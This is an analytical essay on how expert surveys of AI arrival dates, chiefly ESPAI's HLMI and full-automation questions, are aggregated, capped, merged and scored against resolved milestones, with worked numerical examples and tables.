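When the third expert's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the mean hardly changes and the median stays the same, but the geometric mean of odds falls by three quarters. This sensitivity helps if the third expert has good evidence for such a low number and hurts if they are overconfident.

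Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds on ESPAI's data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and in nearly every year many of the fitted curves were also indistinguishable from 0 or 1. For example, the expert with the long tail never answered 100%, but after 120 years their curve is so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1. Unless another expert's curve is at 0, that one curve pushes the group's probability to 100%, however sceptical everyone else is. Computers also store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1, so they round high probabilities to 1 sooner than they round low ones to 0.

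Averaging the years instead of the probabilities fails for a different reason: a few very distant dates can dominate the mean. In 2023, the mean number of years to a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000, while the median was 40. With "never" coded as 100 million years, two such answers among roughly 390 would be enough to produce that mean. Dropping the most distant dates doesn't solve the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded everything beyond 5,000 years, and the mean 50% date for their hardest scenario was still 106 years away, about twice the median.

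That leaves the mean and the median of the probabilities. Taking the median over probabilities gives the same curve as taking it over years. Adamczewski believes this is a theorem but hadn't found a proof. For an odd number of experts with steadily rising curves, the proof is short. If the median probability for 2060 is at least 50%, then more than half of the experts give at least 50% by 2060, so the median of their 50% dates is 2060 or earlier. The same argument works in reverse, and for any other probability.

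On ESPAI's data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, which makes the timing of the event look more certain. The difference is large for FAOL because, by 2100, many of the fitted curves are near 0% and many others are near 100%. Suppose 60 of 100 experts are certain that FAOL will have arrived by some year, and 40 are certain that it won't have. The mean is 60%, but the median is 100%, the same as it would be without the 40 sceptics.

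The mean curve includes disagreement between experts as uncertainty about the date, while the median curve mostly leaves it out. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in that panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. If the same split held for arrival dates, the mean curve would have twice the variance of a typical expert's curve, making it about 1.4 times as wide.

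Adamczewski prefers the median but chose it only for convenience, and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The mean seems safer for polarised questions like FAOL, because planners need to know that 40% of experts disagree with the rest.

### What capping shows about the mean

The geometric mean of odds becomes usable if the analyst first caps extreme probabilities, for example by raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90%. If three experts say 0.1%, 10% and 60%, this cap changes the 0.1% to 10% and raises the group's probability from about 5% to about 21%.

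| Cap | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 5.2% |
| 1% and 99% | 10.6% |
| 10% and 90% | 20.9% |

The choice of cap changes the result fourfold, so Adamczewski rejects this method for a headline figure. He uses it instead to study the ordinary mean, and finds that for both HLMI and FAOL the mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with a cap at 10% and 90%. The same is true of the three invented experts, whose ordinary mean of 23.4% is close to the 20.9% in the last row.

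An analyst who uses the ordinary mean therefore treats a 1 in 1,000 chance almost as if the expert had said 1 in 10. Adamczewski considers this quite extreme, and says it would be odd to ask people when the probability will reach 10% and 90% and then decide anything beyond those values is too extreme to trust.

But there is some reason to distrust answers as extreme as 0.1%. In the geopolitical forecasting tournament, making extreme forecasts more moderate slightly improved the typical forecaster's score but badly hurt the superforecasters' scores. If AI researchers who answer 0.1% resemble the superforecasters, taking the mean discards knowledge, but if they resemble the typical forecaster, it discards overconfidence.

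### Pooling people who answered different questions

ESPAI's average includes people who gave years and people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight, which turned the 17-year and 34-year waits for HLMI in the 2023 round into a single wait of 24 years. They combine every timing result displayed in the journal version this way. The text gives the two dates separately, but the curve looks like the opinion of one rather uncertain group.

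The band around the curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it doesn't show the conflict either. It shows how much the average might change if the team asked another sample of researchers the same questions. It became narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. It includes neither the effect of the wording nor the spread of opinion. Adamczewski calculates that a band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

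He also pools HLMI with FAOL. Fewer people answered the FAOL question, so he resamples their answers until both questions have equal weight, and then takes the median of all the curves. The table compares his result with the separate HLMI and FAOL curves, which he recalculated using ESPAI's method.

| Question | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
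| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged curve reaches 80% before either of the separate ones. It takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. Pooling two groups that disagree should make the forecast less certain, but here it looks more certain because the last row also switches from the mean to the median. To show the effect of merging alone, all three rows would have to use the same method.

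The merged 50% date also depends heavily on the equal weights. Suppose five people give the HLMI question 50% dates of 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2060, and five give the FAOL question 2085, 2095, 2100, 2120 and "never". The median is halfway between 2060 and 2085, around 2072, and nobody's date is within 12 years of it. The median moves to 2050 if each HLMI answer counts twice, or to 2095 if each FAOL answer does. The real answers overlap much more, so the real median would move less. But ESPAI had more than twice as many answers on HLMI as on FAOL, so the merged date would have been earlier without resampling.

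Adamczewski shows the spread of opinion beside the merged curve. For 2048, the merged probability is 20%, and the middle half of the experts' curves runs from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He accepts that some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions rather than disagreement between experts.

### One headline or two?

The argument for a merged result is that readers will reduce the survey to one number anyway, and they tend to choose the same one. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Publishing the two separately was supposed to encourage nuance, but most readers of those seven publications never learned that a second date exists. The sample is small, but it strongly favors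 the HLMI date.

He also argues that ESPAI treats conflicting answers inconsistently. If they should be kept separate, ESPAI should also publish separate curves for the two timing formats, which it doesn't.

AI Impacts takes the opposite approach, at least for differences between questions. It says it has kept all the wordings in later surveys because the answers are sensitive to them, and that it highlights this sensitivity when it reports results. A single merged date would remove the clearest warning that the answers are unreliable. Some readers pass that warning on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leads with the 2047 date but mentions the effect of asking about full automation among the limitations of expert surveys. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives both dates from the newest round.

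A merged date is also hard to interpret. Only the HLMI question assumes undisrupted science, so the merged curve mixes a conditional forecast with an unconditional one. Nobody was recorded answering both questions, and perhaps no one who answered both would settle on 2073, since someone who noticed the conflict might keep their HLMI date and move their FAOL date to match, or the reverse. Adamczewski suggests saying that "the median expert thinks" there is a 20% chance by 2048, while admitting that no expert directly answered a question about that year.

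It's also reasonable to give HLMI more weight than FAOL instead of weighting them equally. Grace and colleagues had a third way of estimating when AI will reach human level. They asked respondents how much of the remaining distance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended that pace into the future. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports giving HLMI more weight but isn't decisive, because the method covers one area at a time and ignores acceleration.

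People still read the merged result selectively. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a forum post, quotes it and offers people with short timelines a $10,000 bet about superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. The merged date is later than the HLMI date of 2047 but decades earlier than the FAOL date, so someone who had heard only the FAOL date could have written the opposite title. The title also understates the change, since respondents to the HLMI question put the chance at about 50% by 2047, while the merged summary describes arrival by 2048 as "unlikely".

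Of the two approaches, publishing both dates side by side is more faithful to what people said. Adamczewski's suggestion to stop quoting a single year is better still. For short summaries, he recommends giving two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates. This works equally well for separate results. For HLMI in 2023, the summary would be "20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110", which is hard to mistake for a precise prediction.

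In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis and its open-source code, which lets anyone change the weights, the curves or the method of averaging. The older system relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. But AI Impacts hasn't merged its two dates into one, and its results from the December 2024 round still give HLMI and FAOL separately.

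### The chance that it never happens

A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a belief that the event may never happen. Suppose an expert says 30 years for 10%, 80 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. ESPAI's team replaces "never" with 100 million years. The gamma curve that best fits these answers by squared error passes through the first two points and is at 100% long before year 100 million. It reaches 90% after about 170 years, around 2190, although the expert said the probability would never get that high.

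Ignoring the third answer again adds only 0.01 to the error. This probably explains why Grace and colleagues found that their results didn't depend on the exact number they substituted for "never". For an expert like this one, the curve is at 100% whether the number is one million or one billion. Their finding shows that the choice of number is harmless, but the method can still produce a curve that ignores the expert's answer.

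Analysts could add a third parameter c, the probability that the event ever happens, and use

F(t) = c × G(t)

where G is a curve that reaches 100%. The expert who said "never" for 90% must have a c between 50% and 90%. But three answers can't determine c precisely. An HLMI respondent who gives 10%, 30% and 50% for years 10, 20 and 40 might have a curve that levels off at 60%, or one that climbs slowly to 100% over a few centuries. The survey has to ask about "never" directly, as Dreksler and colleagues did for subjective experience in AI.

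The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) split the question in two, asking its expert panel first for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then for the year this will happen if it does. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 80% for the first question. For the second, the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. FRI's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so these dates aren't directly comparable with those for HLMI or FAOL.

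The heading of that part of the report gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition. For an expert who holds exactly these views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% rather than 50%, because the expert's overall probability for any year up to 2100 is 80% of the conditional one.

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
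| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This expert's unconditional 50% date is therefore the 62.5th percentile of their conditional curve, which must be later than 2050. That percentile is halfway between the 50th and 75th, so a straight line between those two points gives a date of 2057 or 2058. The correction grows quickly as the chance of arrival falls. For an expert who gave 55% instead of 80%, the 50% date would be at the 91st percentile, and an expert who gave 45% would have no 50% date before 2100.

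Multiplying the two answers gives the exact probability for one expert, but multiplying the panel's medians may not give the panel's median, because the median expert on the first question may not be the median expert on the second. Suppose three experts give AGI before 2100 a 95%, 80% and 40% chance, and, if it does come before 2100, give it a 30%, 50% and 80% chance respectively of coming by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall probabilities for 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 32%, so the median is 32%. FRI could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

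## How accurate have these forecasts been, and can they be corrected?

An expert's forecasts can obey every rule of probability and still be wrong by decades. Suppose an expert gives every new AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 80, and the milestones all arrive after about 10 years. The probabilities rise over time as they should, so they pass every consistency check. Adding 30 years to every date in a coherent forecast leaves it coherent. The expert's forecasts are poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen, and only comparing them with outcomes can show this.

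Repairing inconsistent answers doesn't correct a bias that experts share, because biased answers can still be consistent. Averaging reduces noise but not this bias, so if experts' dates tend to be 30 years too late, the average of 1,000 experts will also be about 30 years too late.

### The 2016 milestones

ESPAI's forecasts of HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation) can't be scored yet, but its 2016 round also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked these in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), using the median answers of respondents who gave years. Under the survey's definition, a task was feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so he compared forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with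 what labs had publicly shown after 6.5 years.

| Median forecast for year 5.5 | Milestones | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts implied that about 9 milestones would be feasible, and Levermore judged that 10 were, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Another edition of the post gives the score as 0.19 without explaining the difference.

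Most milestones had no stated probability for year 5.5, so Levermore rounded down to the last one given before then. If the median expert said 10% by year 3 and 50% by year 10, he counted 10%. He raised any probability below 10% to 10%. He thought rounding down penalised the experts unfairly, but his published table suggests it didn't. Drawing straight lines between the stated points gives a score of 0.22, slightly worse than his score. This raises the probabilities of both met and unmet milestones. For beating the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds, which he judged unmet, the forecast rises from 50% to 80%.

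The experts were therefore about right on the total but much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. They would also have scored 0.22 if they had given all 32 milestones the same 28% chance. Their ranking did contain some information, since shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsens the score to 0.27 on average. Levermore got 0.31 from a single, unlucky shuffle. Progress was faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

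Levermore also tested whether the experts leaned early or late. The score worsened to 0.27 when he made every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times closer. He took this as mild evidence against timelines that differ from the experts' by more than that factor. Applying his stated method to his table reproduces the experts' score of 0.21 but gives only 0.24 and 0.25 for the shifted dates. Those differences are small enough for one or two verdicts to matter. In the comments under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he wrote that he thought GPT-4 could write the high-school history essay, a milestone he had marked as unmet. Changing that verdict raises the experts' score to 0.24.

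### Forecasts made since 2022

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The table below shows the probabilities participants assigned to what happened. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* uses them as part of the evidence that participants underestimated AI.

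| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting carbon-capture machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so their error on AI doesn't come from a general reluctance to forecast change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation across all the questions. This large gain came from individual errors cancelling out, but on AI the errors tended to be in the same direction.

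The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since been similarly surprised. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented below the article that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A score of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three. One question is also too little evidence to calibrate a whole panel.

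A wider comparison, Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that most forecasts were too slow. It checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd found that his own forecasts had also been too slow. Some prominent forecasts were much too fast, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published by the AI Futures Project. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one of the scenario's writers estimates that actual progress was about 65% of the pace it depicted.

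ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds are harder to score because many of their forecasts can't be checked yet. For example, they put the chance of several milestones by 2028 at 50% or more, including building a payment-processing website from scratch. The clearest early evidence concerns mathematics. All the rounds asked when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and the 2016 respondents who gave years put the 50% date 35 years away, in 2051. AI reached a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. That is a different contest, and a gold-level score doesn't require beating the best human, but the result still makes 2051 look much too late for the Putnam.

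Some respondents may not know what AI can already do. Levermore judged that AI could win the World Series of Poker by February 2023, but the October 2023 survey still included a question about when this would become feasible. Grace and colleagues repeated all the 2016 tasks, whether or not they thought AI had achieved them. Of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. Some of that delay is automatic, since a task that people in 2016 expected by 2021 can't get a date before 2022 in the next survey. But someone who believes that AI has already done a task should answer zero years, and if many respondents don't know that it has, part of the error in their forecasts comes from misjudging what AI can do now.

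### Which timing format has been nearer the truth?

Respondents who give years forecast earlier dates than those who give probabilities, and the ESPAI team doesn't know whether either format is more accurate.

In 2008, Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues compared the two approaches on quantities whose true values could be checked. Participants chose between a bet on the quantity and a bet on a wheel with a marked sector. One method kept the sector the same size and varied the value, which is like asking for years. The other kept the value the same and varied the size of the sector, which is like asking for probabilities. Fixing the value produced answers that were slightly but consistently more accurate, more precise and more often in a possible order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. This favours ESPAI's probability questions, but a series of choices between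 bets may guide people better than three empty boxes.

Levermore's score covers only the people who gave years, so it can't settle the question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also has the median answers of those who gave probabilities, for 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats can be compared on 15 milestones for which the people who gave years put the 50% date exactly 10 years away. For that same 10-year date, the people who gave probabilities gave less than 50% for seven milestones, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. Their average was 42%, so the gap between formats was smaller for these milestones than for HLMI, where one group gave 50% for year 40 and the other gave 30%.

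Scoring the probability format against Levermore's verdicts requires its forecasts for year 5.5. The simplest way to estimate them is to assume that each probability rises in a straight line from zero to the answer for year 10. The table also uses straight lines for the other format.

| | Respondents gave years | Respondents gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones expected by year 5.5 (10 happened) | 9.2 | 7.1 |
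| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Milestones expected by year 10 | about 18 | about 13 |

The years format was closer on the total, but the probability format had the better Brier score. Changing one verdict would shift the scores by more than the difference between them, so the formats effectively tied.

The last row offers a better test. The 2016 survey ran in May and June, so its 10-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. If 16 or more of the 32 milestones were feasible by then, the total is closer to the forecast of people who gave years, and if 15 or fewer were, it is closer to the other group's. Levermore had counted 10 by early 2023, or 11 with the essay. Someone would have to judge the remaining 21 by the same standard, preferably without knowing which verdicts favour which format. A clear result would show which format is better for tasks expected within about a decade, but not necessarily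 for HLMI, where the gap between the formats is larger and may have other causes.

### Correcting dates for past errors

The AI Futures Project moved the dates in *AI 2027* later, the reverse of the obvious correction for forecasts that have been too late. The scenario depicts a takeoff, in which AI speeds up its own development until it far surpasses humans. The AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the depicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

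The same calculation for ESPAI requires assuming that the error is either proportional to the wait or a fixed number of years. If milestones that experts expect in 10 years typically arrive in 6, experts could be overestimating each wait by two thirds or by 4 years. In the 2023 round, the wait for a 50% chance was 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

| | Stated 50% date | If waits should be 60% as long | If dates should be 4 years earlier |
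|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2047 | about 2038 | 2043 |
| FAOL | 2116 | about 2079 | 2112 |

Both corrections fit forecasts for the next 10 years equally well, so those forecasts can't show which column is right. To use either correction, an analyst has to assume the error keeps the same form for waits several times as long as any tested.

The past error and the error in the current forecast must also have the same cause. If experts predicted programming test results too late because they didn't expect companies to spend so much on computing power, that tells us little about when robots will be able to fold laundry. And experts must not have corrected the error themselves. Someone whose forecasts were too late in 2022 may have noticed by 2023 and moved their dates earlier, in which case a correction based on the 2022 errors would count the same evidence twice.

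Even the direction of the correction depends on which forecasts the analyst uses. The 2016 milestones justify almost no correction, since about 9 were expected and 10 happened, while the 2022 tournament suggests moving dates earlier. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Resolved forecasts on other subjects can't substitute, because a forecasting method can be well calibrated overall and still need correcting on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

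The milestones that resolve first are also a skewed sample, because they all happened fairly soon after the survey. Of the ten that Levermore judged feasible, six had 50% dates in 2026, so they arrived at least three years early. An analyst who looked only at those ten would conclude that experts underestimate the pace of progress. But four of the other 22, including laundry and the video game StarCraft 2, had not been judged feasible even though their 50% dates had passed. The analyst can avoid this bias by keeping every unmet milestone in the data and recording its date as "later than February 2023".

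Milestones that people can judge quickly also tend to be ones that AI does well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests with mechanically scored answers favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He cites internal OpenAI data from June to October 2026, when the length of real research tasks that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly than extrapolations from test results predicted. If he is right, forecasts could underestimate progress on tests while being about right, or too early, on full automation.

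HLMI has a further problem because it requires machines to be able to do every task. If machines become able to do 99 of 100 tasks in half the expected time, but the last one on schedule, HLMI still arrives on schedule. The slowest tasks therefore matter most for its date, and forecasts about them are the last that can be checked.

### Pushing averages away from 50%

An average of many experts' probabilities is often closer to 50% than it should be, partly because random errors pull extreme answers towards the middle. Experts may also have different evidence. If five people each have a separate good reason to say 70%, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the parameters of their respondents' curves rather than the mean of the probabilities, and one reason they gave was that this method resists the pull towards 50%.

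Analysts can undo the compression by multiplying the log-odds of the average by a number a greater than 1:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, 10% becomes 1.2%, 20% becomes 5.9% and 90% becomes 98.8%, while 50% stays the same. In the 2023 forecast for HLMI, this lowers the chance by 2027 from 10% to 1.2% but leaves the 50% date at 2047, so the correction can't help if the whole forecast is decades late. It also makes the conflict between the questions worse, because the gap between the chances of HLMI and FAOL by 2047 grows from at least 30 points to at least 44.

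Near-term results in the 2016 data do not support making the forecasts more extreme. They could have justified this correction if events that experts called unlikely had happened even less often than forecast, and events they called likely even more often, but the reverse was true. With straight lines between the stated points, the 24 milestones with forecasts below 50% had an average forecast of 17%, and 25% of them happened. The other eight had an average forecast of 63%, and 50% happened. Both differences could be due to chance, and medians suffer less from compression than averages do.

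For this correction to work on dates decades away, the experts would also need separate evidence. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and use the same systems, and much of the spread in ESPAI's answers comes from the wording of the questions. If a thousand researchers say 70% for the same reason, that reason should count only once, so their agreement doesn't justify raising the average to 84% (again with a = 2).

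### Weighting experts by their track record

Coherence weighting gives more influence to experts whose own answers are consistent. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that instead weights experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers. An expert gives a low, middle and high value for each question, and the analyst counts how many true answers fall in each of the four ranges these values create. With ESPAI's 10%, 50% and 90% points, about 10% of events should arrive before a well-calibrated expert's first date, 40% between the first and second, 40% between the second and third, and 10% after the third.

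The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose one expert's ten milestones fall in the four ranges as 1, 4, 4 and 1. These counts exactly match the expected ones, so the score is 1. Another expert's milestones fall as 5, 4, 1 and 0, because most arrived earlier than expected, and the score is about 0.004. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. If these two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 250 times as much weight as the second. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a chosen minimum.

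ESPAI has too little data on each respondent to judge individual accuracy. Each respondent forecast only four milestones, drawn at random, and even a perfectly calibrated respondent has a 1 in 16 chance of seeing all four arrive before the dates they gave for a 50% probability. Some respondents' forecasts would look too late through bad luck, and others would seem accurate because the respondents drew easier milestones.

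Asking more questions helps less than it seems to, because the outcomes are related. A few years of fast progress will bring many milestones forward together and make everyone who tends to predict early dates look accurate. If the outcomes of 32 milestones have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information about a forecaster's general tendency to predict too early or too late as about 3 independent outcomes (32 divided by 1 + 31 × 0.3). Based on Todd's comparison, performance weighting would give company leaders more weight, but it's hard to tell from 18 months whether they understood the technology better or would have predicted rapid progress in any period.

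Short-run accuracy can justify changing forecast dates decades away only if skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones and the accurate forecasters disagree with the rest about the long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested the second condition in its tournament, though for catastrophic risks by 2100 rather than arrival dates. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on those risks were all close to zero, so giving the accurate forecasters more weight would hardly have changed the group's answer. FRI concluded that short-run accuracy was limited evidence about whose long-run views to trust. The result doesn't show that forecasting skill fades with distance, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

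### What moved the HLMI date by 13 years?

ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then from 2060 to 2047 by October 2023. Grace and colleagues found that, among respondents who gave years, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 10,000. The respondents may have learned something, the survey may have reached different people, or respondents may hold their beliefs so loosely that a year of news can shift their forecasts by more than a decade.

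A change in the sample doesn't explain the shorter forecasts in 2023. That round added four venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from these had similar opinions to those from the original two. The question formats don't explain the difference either. Even the respondents who gave probabilities, the format that produces later forecasts, implied a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 for both formats combined in 2022.

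New information is a more plausible cause, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. A small change in probability can move the date by 13 years, because the HLMI curve rises by only about a percentage point a year near its middle. If the 2022 respondents would have given HLMI about a 37% chance of arriving by 2047, they needed to raise that by 13 points to reach 50%. This changes the odds from 0.59 to 1, which requires evidence only 1.7 times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2047 as if it is not. A year of dramatic improvement in chatbots could reasonably be evidence that strong.

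The shorter-term milestones moved by an average of one year across the 32 tasks in both rounds, compared with thirteen years for HLMI, and 11 of them moved later. This gap looks like a sign of instability, since news about AI should affect forecasts of essays and songs at least as much as forecasts of HLMI. It is fairer to compare the shifts as a proportion of the wait, which makes the gap far smaller, though still noticeable. If a task's 50% date moved from 2032 in the 2022 survey to 2031 in the 2023 survey, the wait fell from ten years to eight, or by 20%, while the wait for HLMI fell by 35%.

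Random instability can't have caused the shift, because errors in both directions would largely cancel among the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question. The instability would have to push many people's answers in the same direction, as it might if vivid news made early dates easier to imagine. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the signal is stronger because prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction as the surveys. This agreement is some evidence that a quirk of ESPAI's questions didn't cause the shift, but it is weaker evidence against a shared overreaction, because the people who trade in those markets and build those models saw the same chatbots as the survey respondents.

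A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so revisions to a sound forecast shouldn't have a predictable direction. ESPAI's HLMI date has moved earlier three times, from 2061 to 2060, then to 2047 and, in the December 2024 round, to 2042. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern isn't suspicious yet, though it would be after several more moves in the same direction.

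Surveying the same people again would show whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. When Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, the group's date moved 14 years in the opposite direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A better design would randomly split a panel in half, then survey one half again after two weeks with little news and the other after a year of news. If the first half's dates hold steady and the second half's move, news is changing people's beliefs. Judging whether the new dates are more accurate would still require knowing the outcomes.
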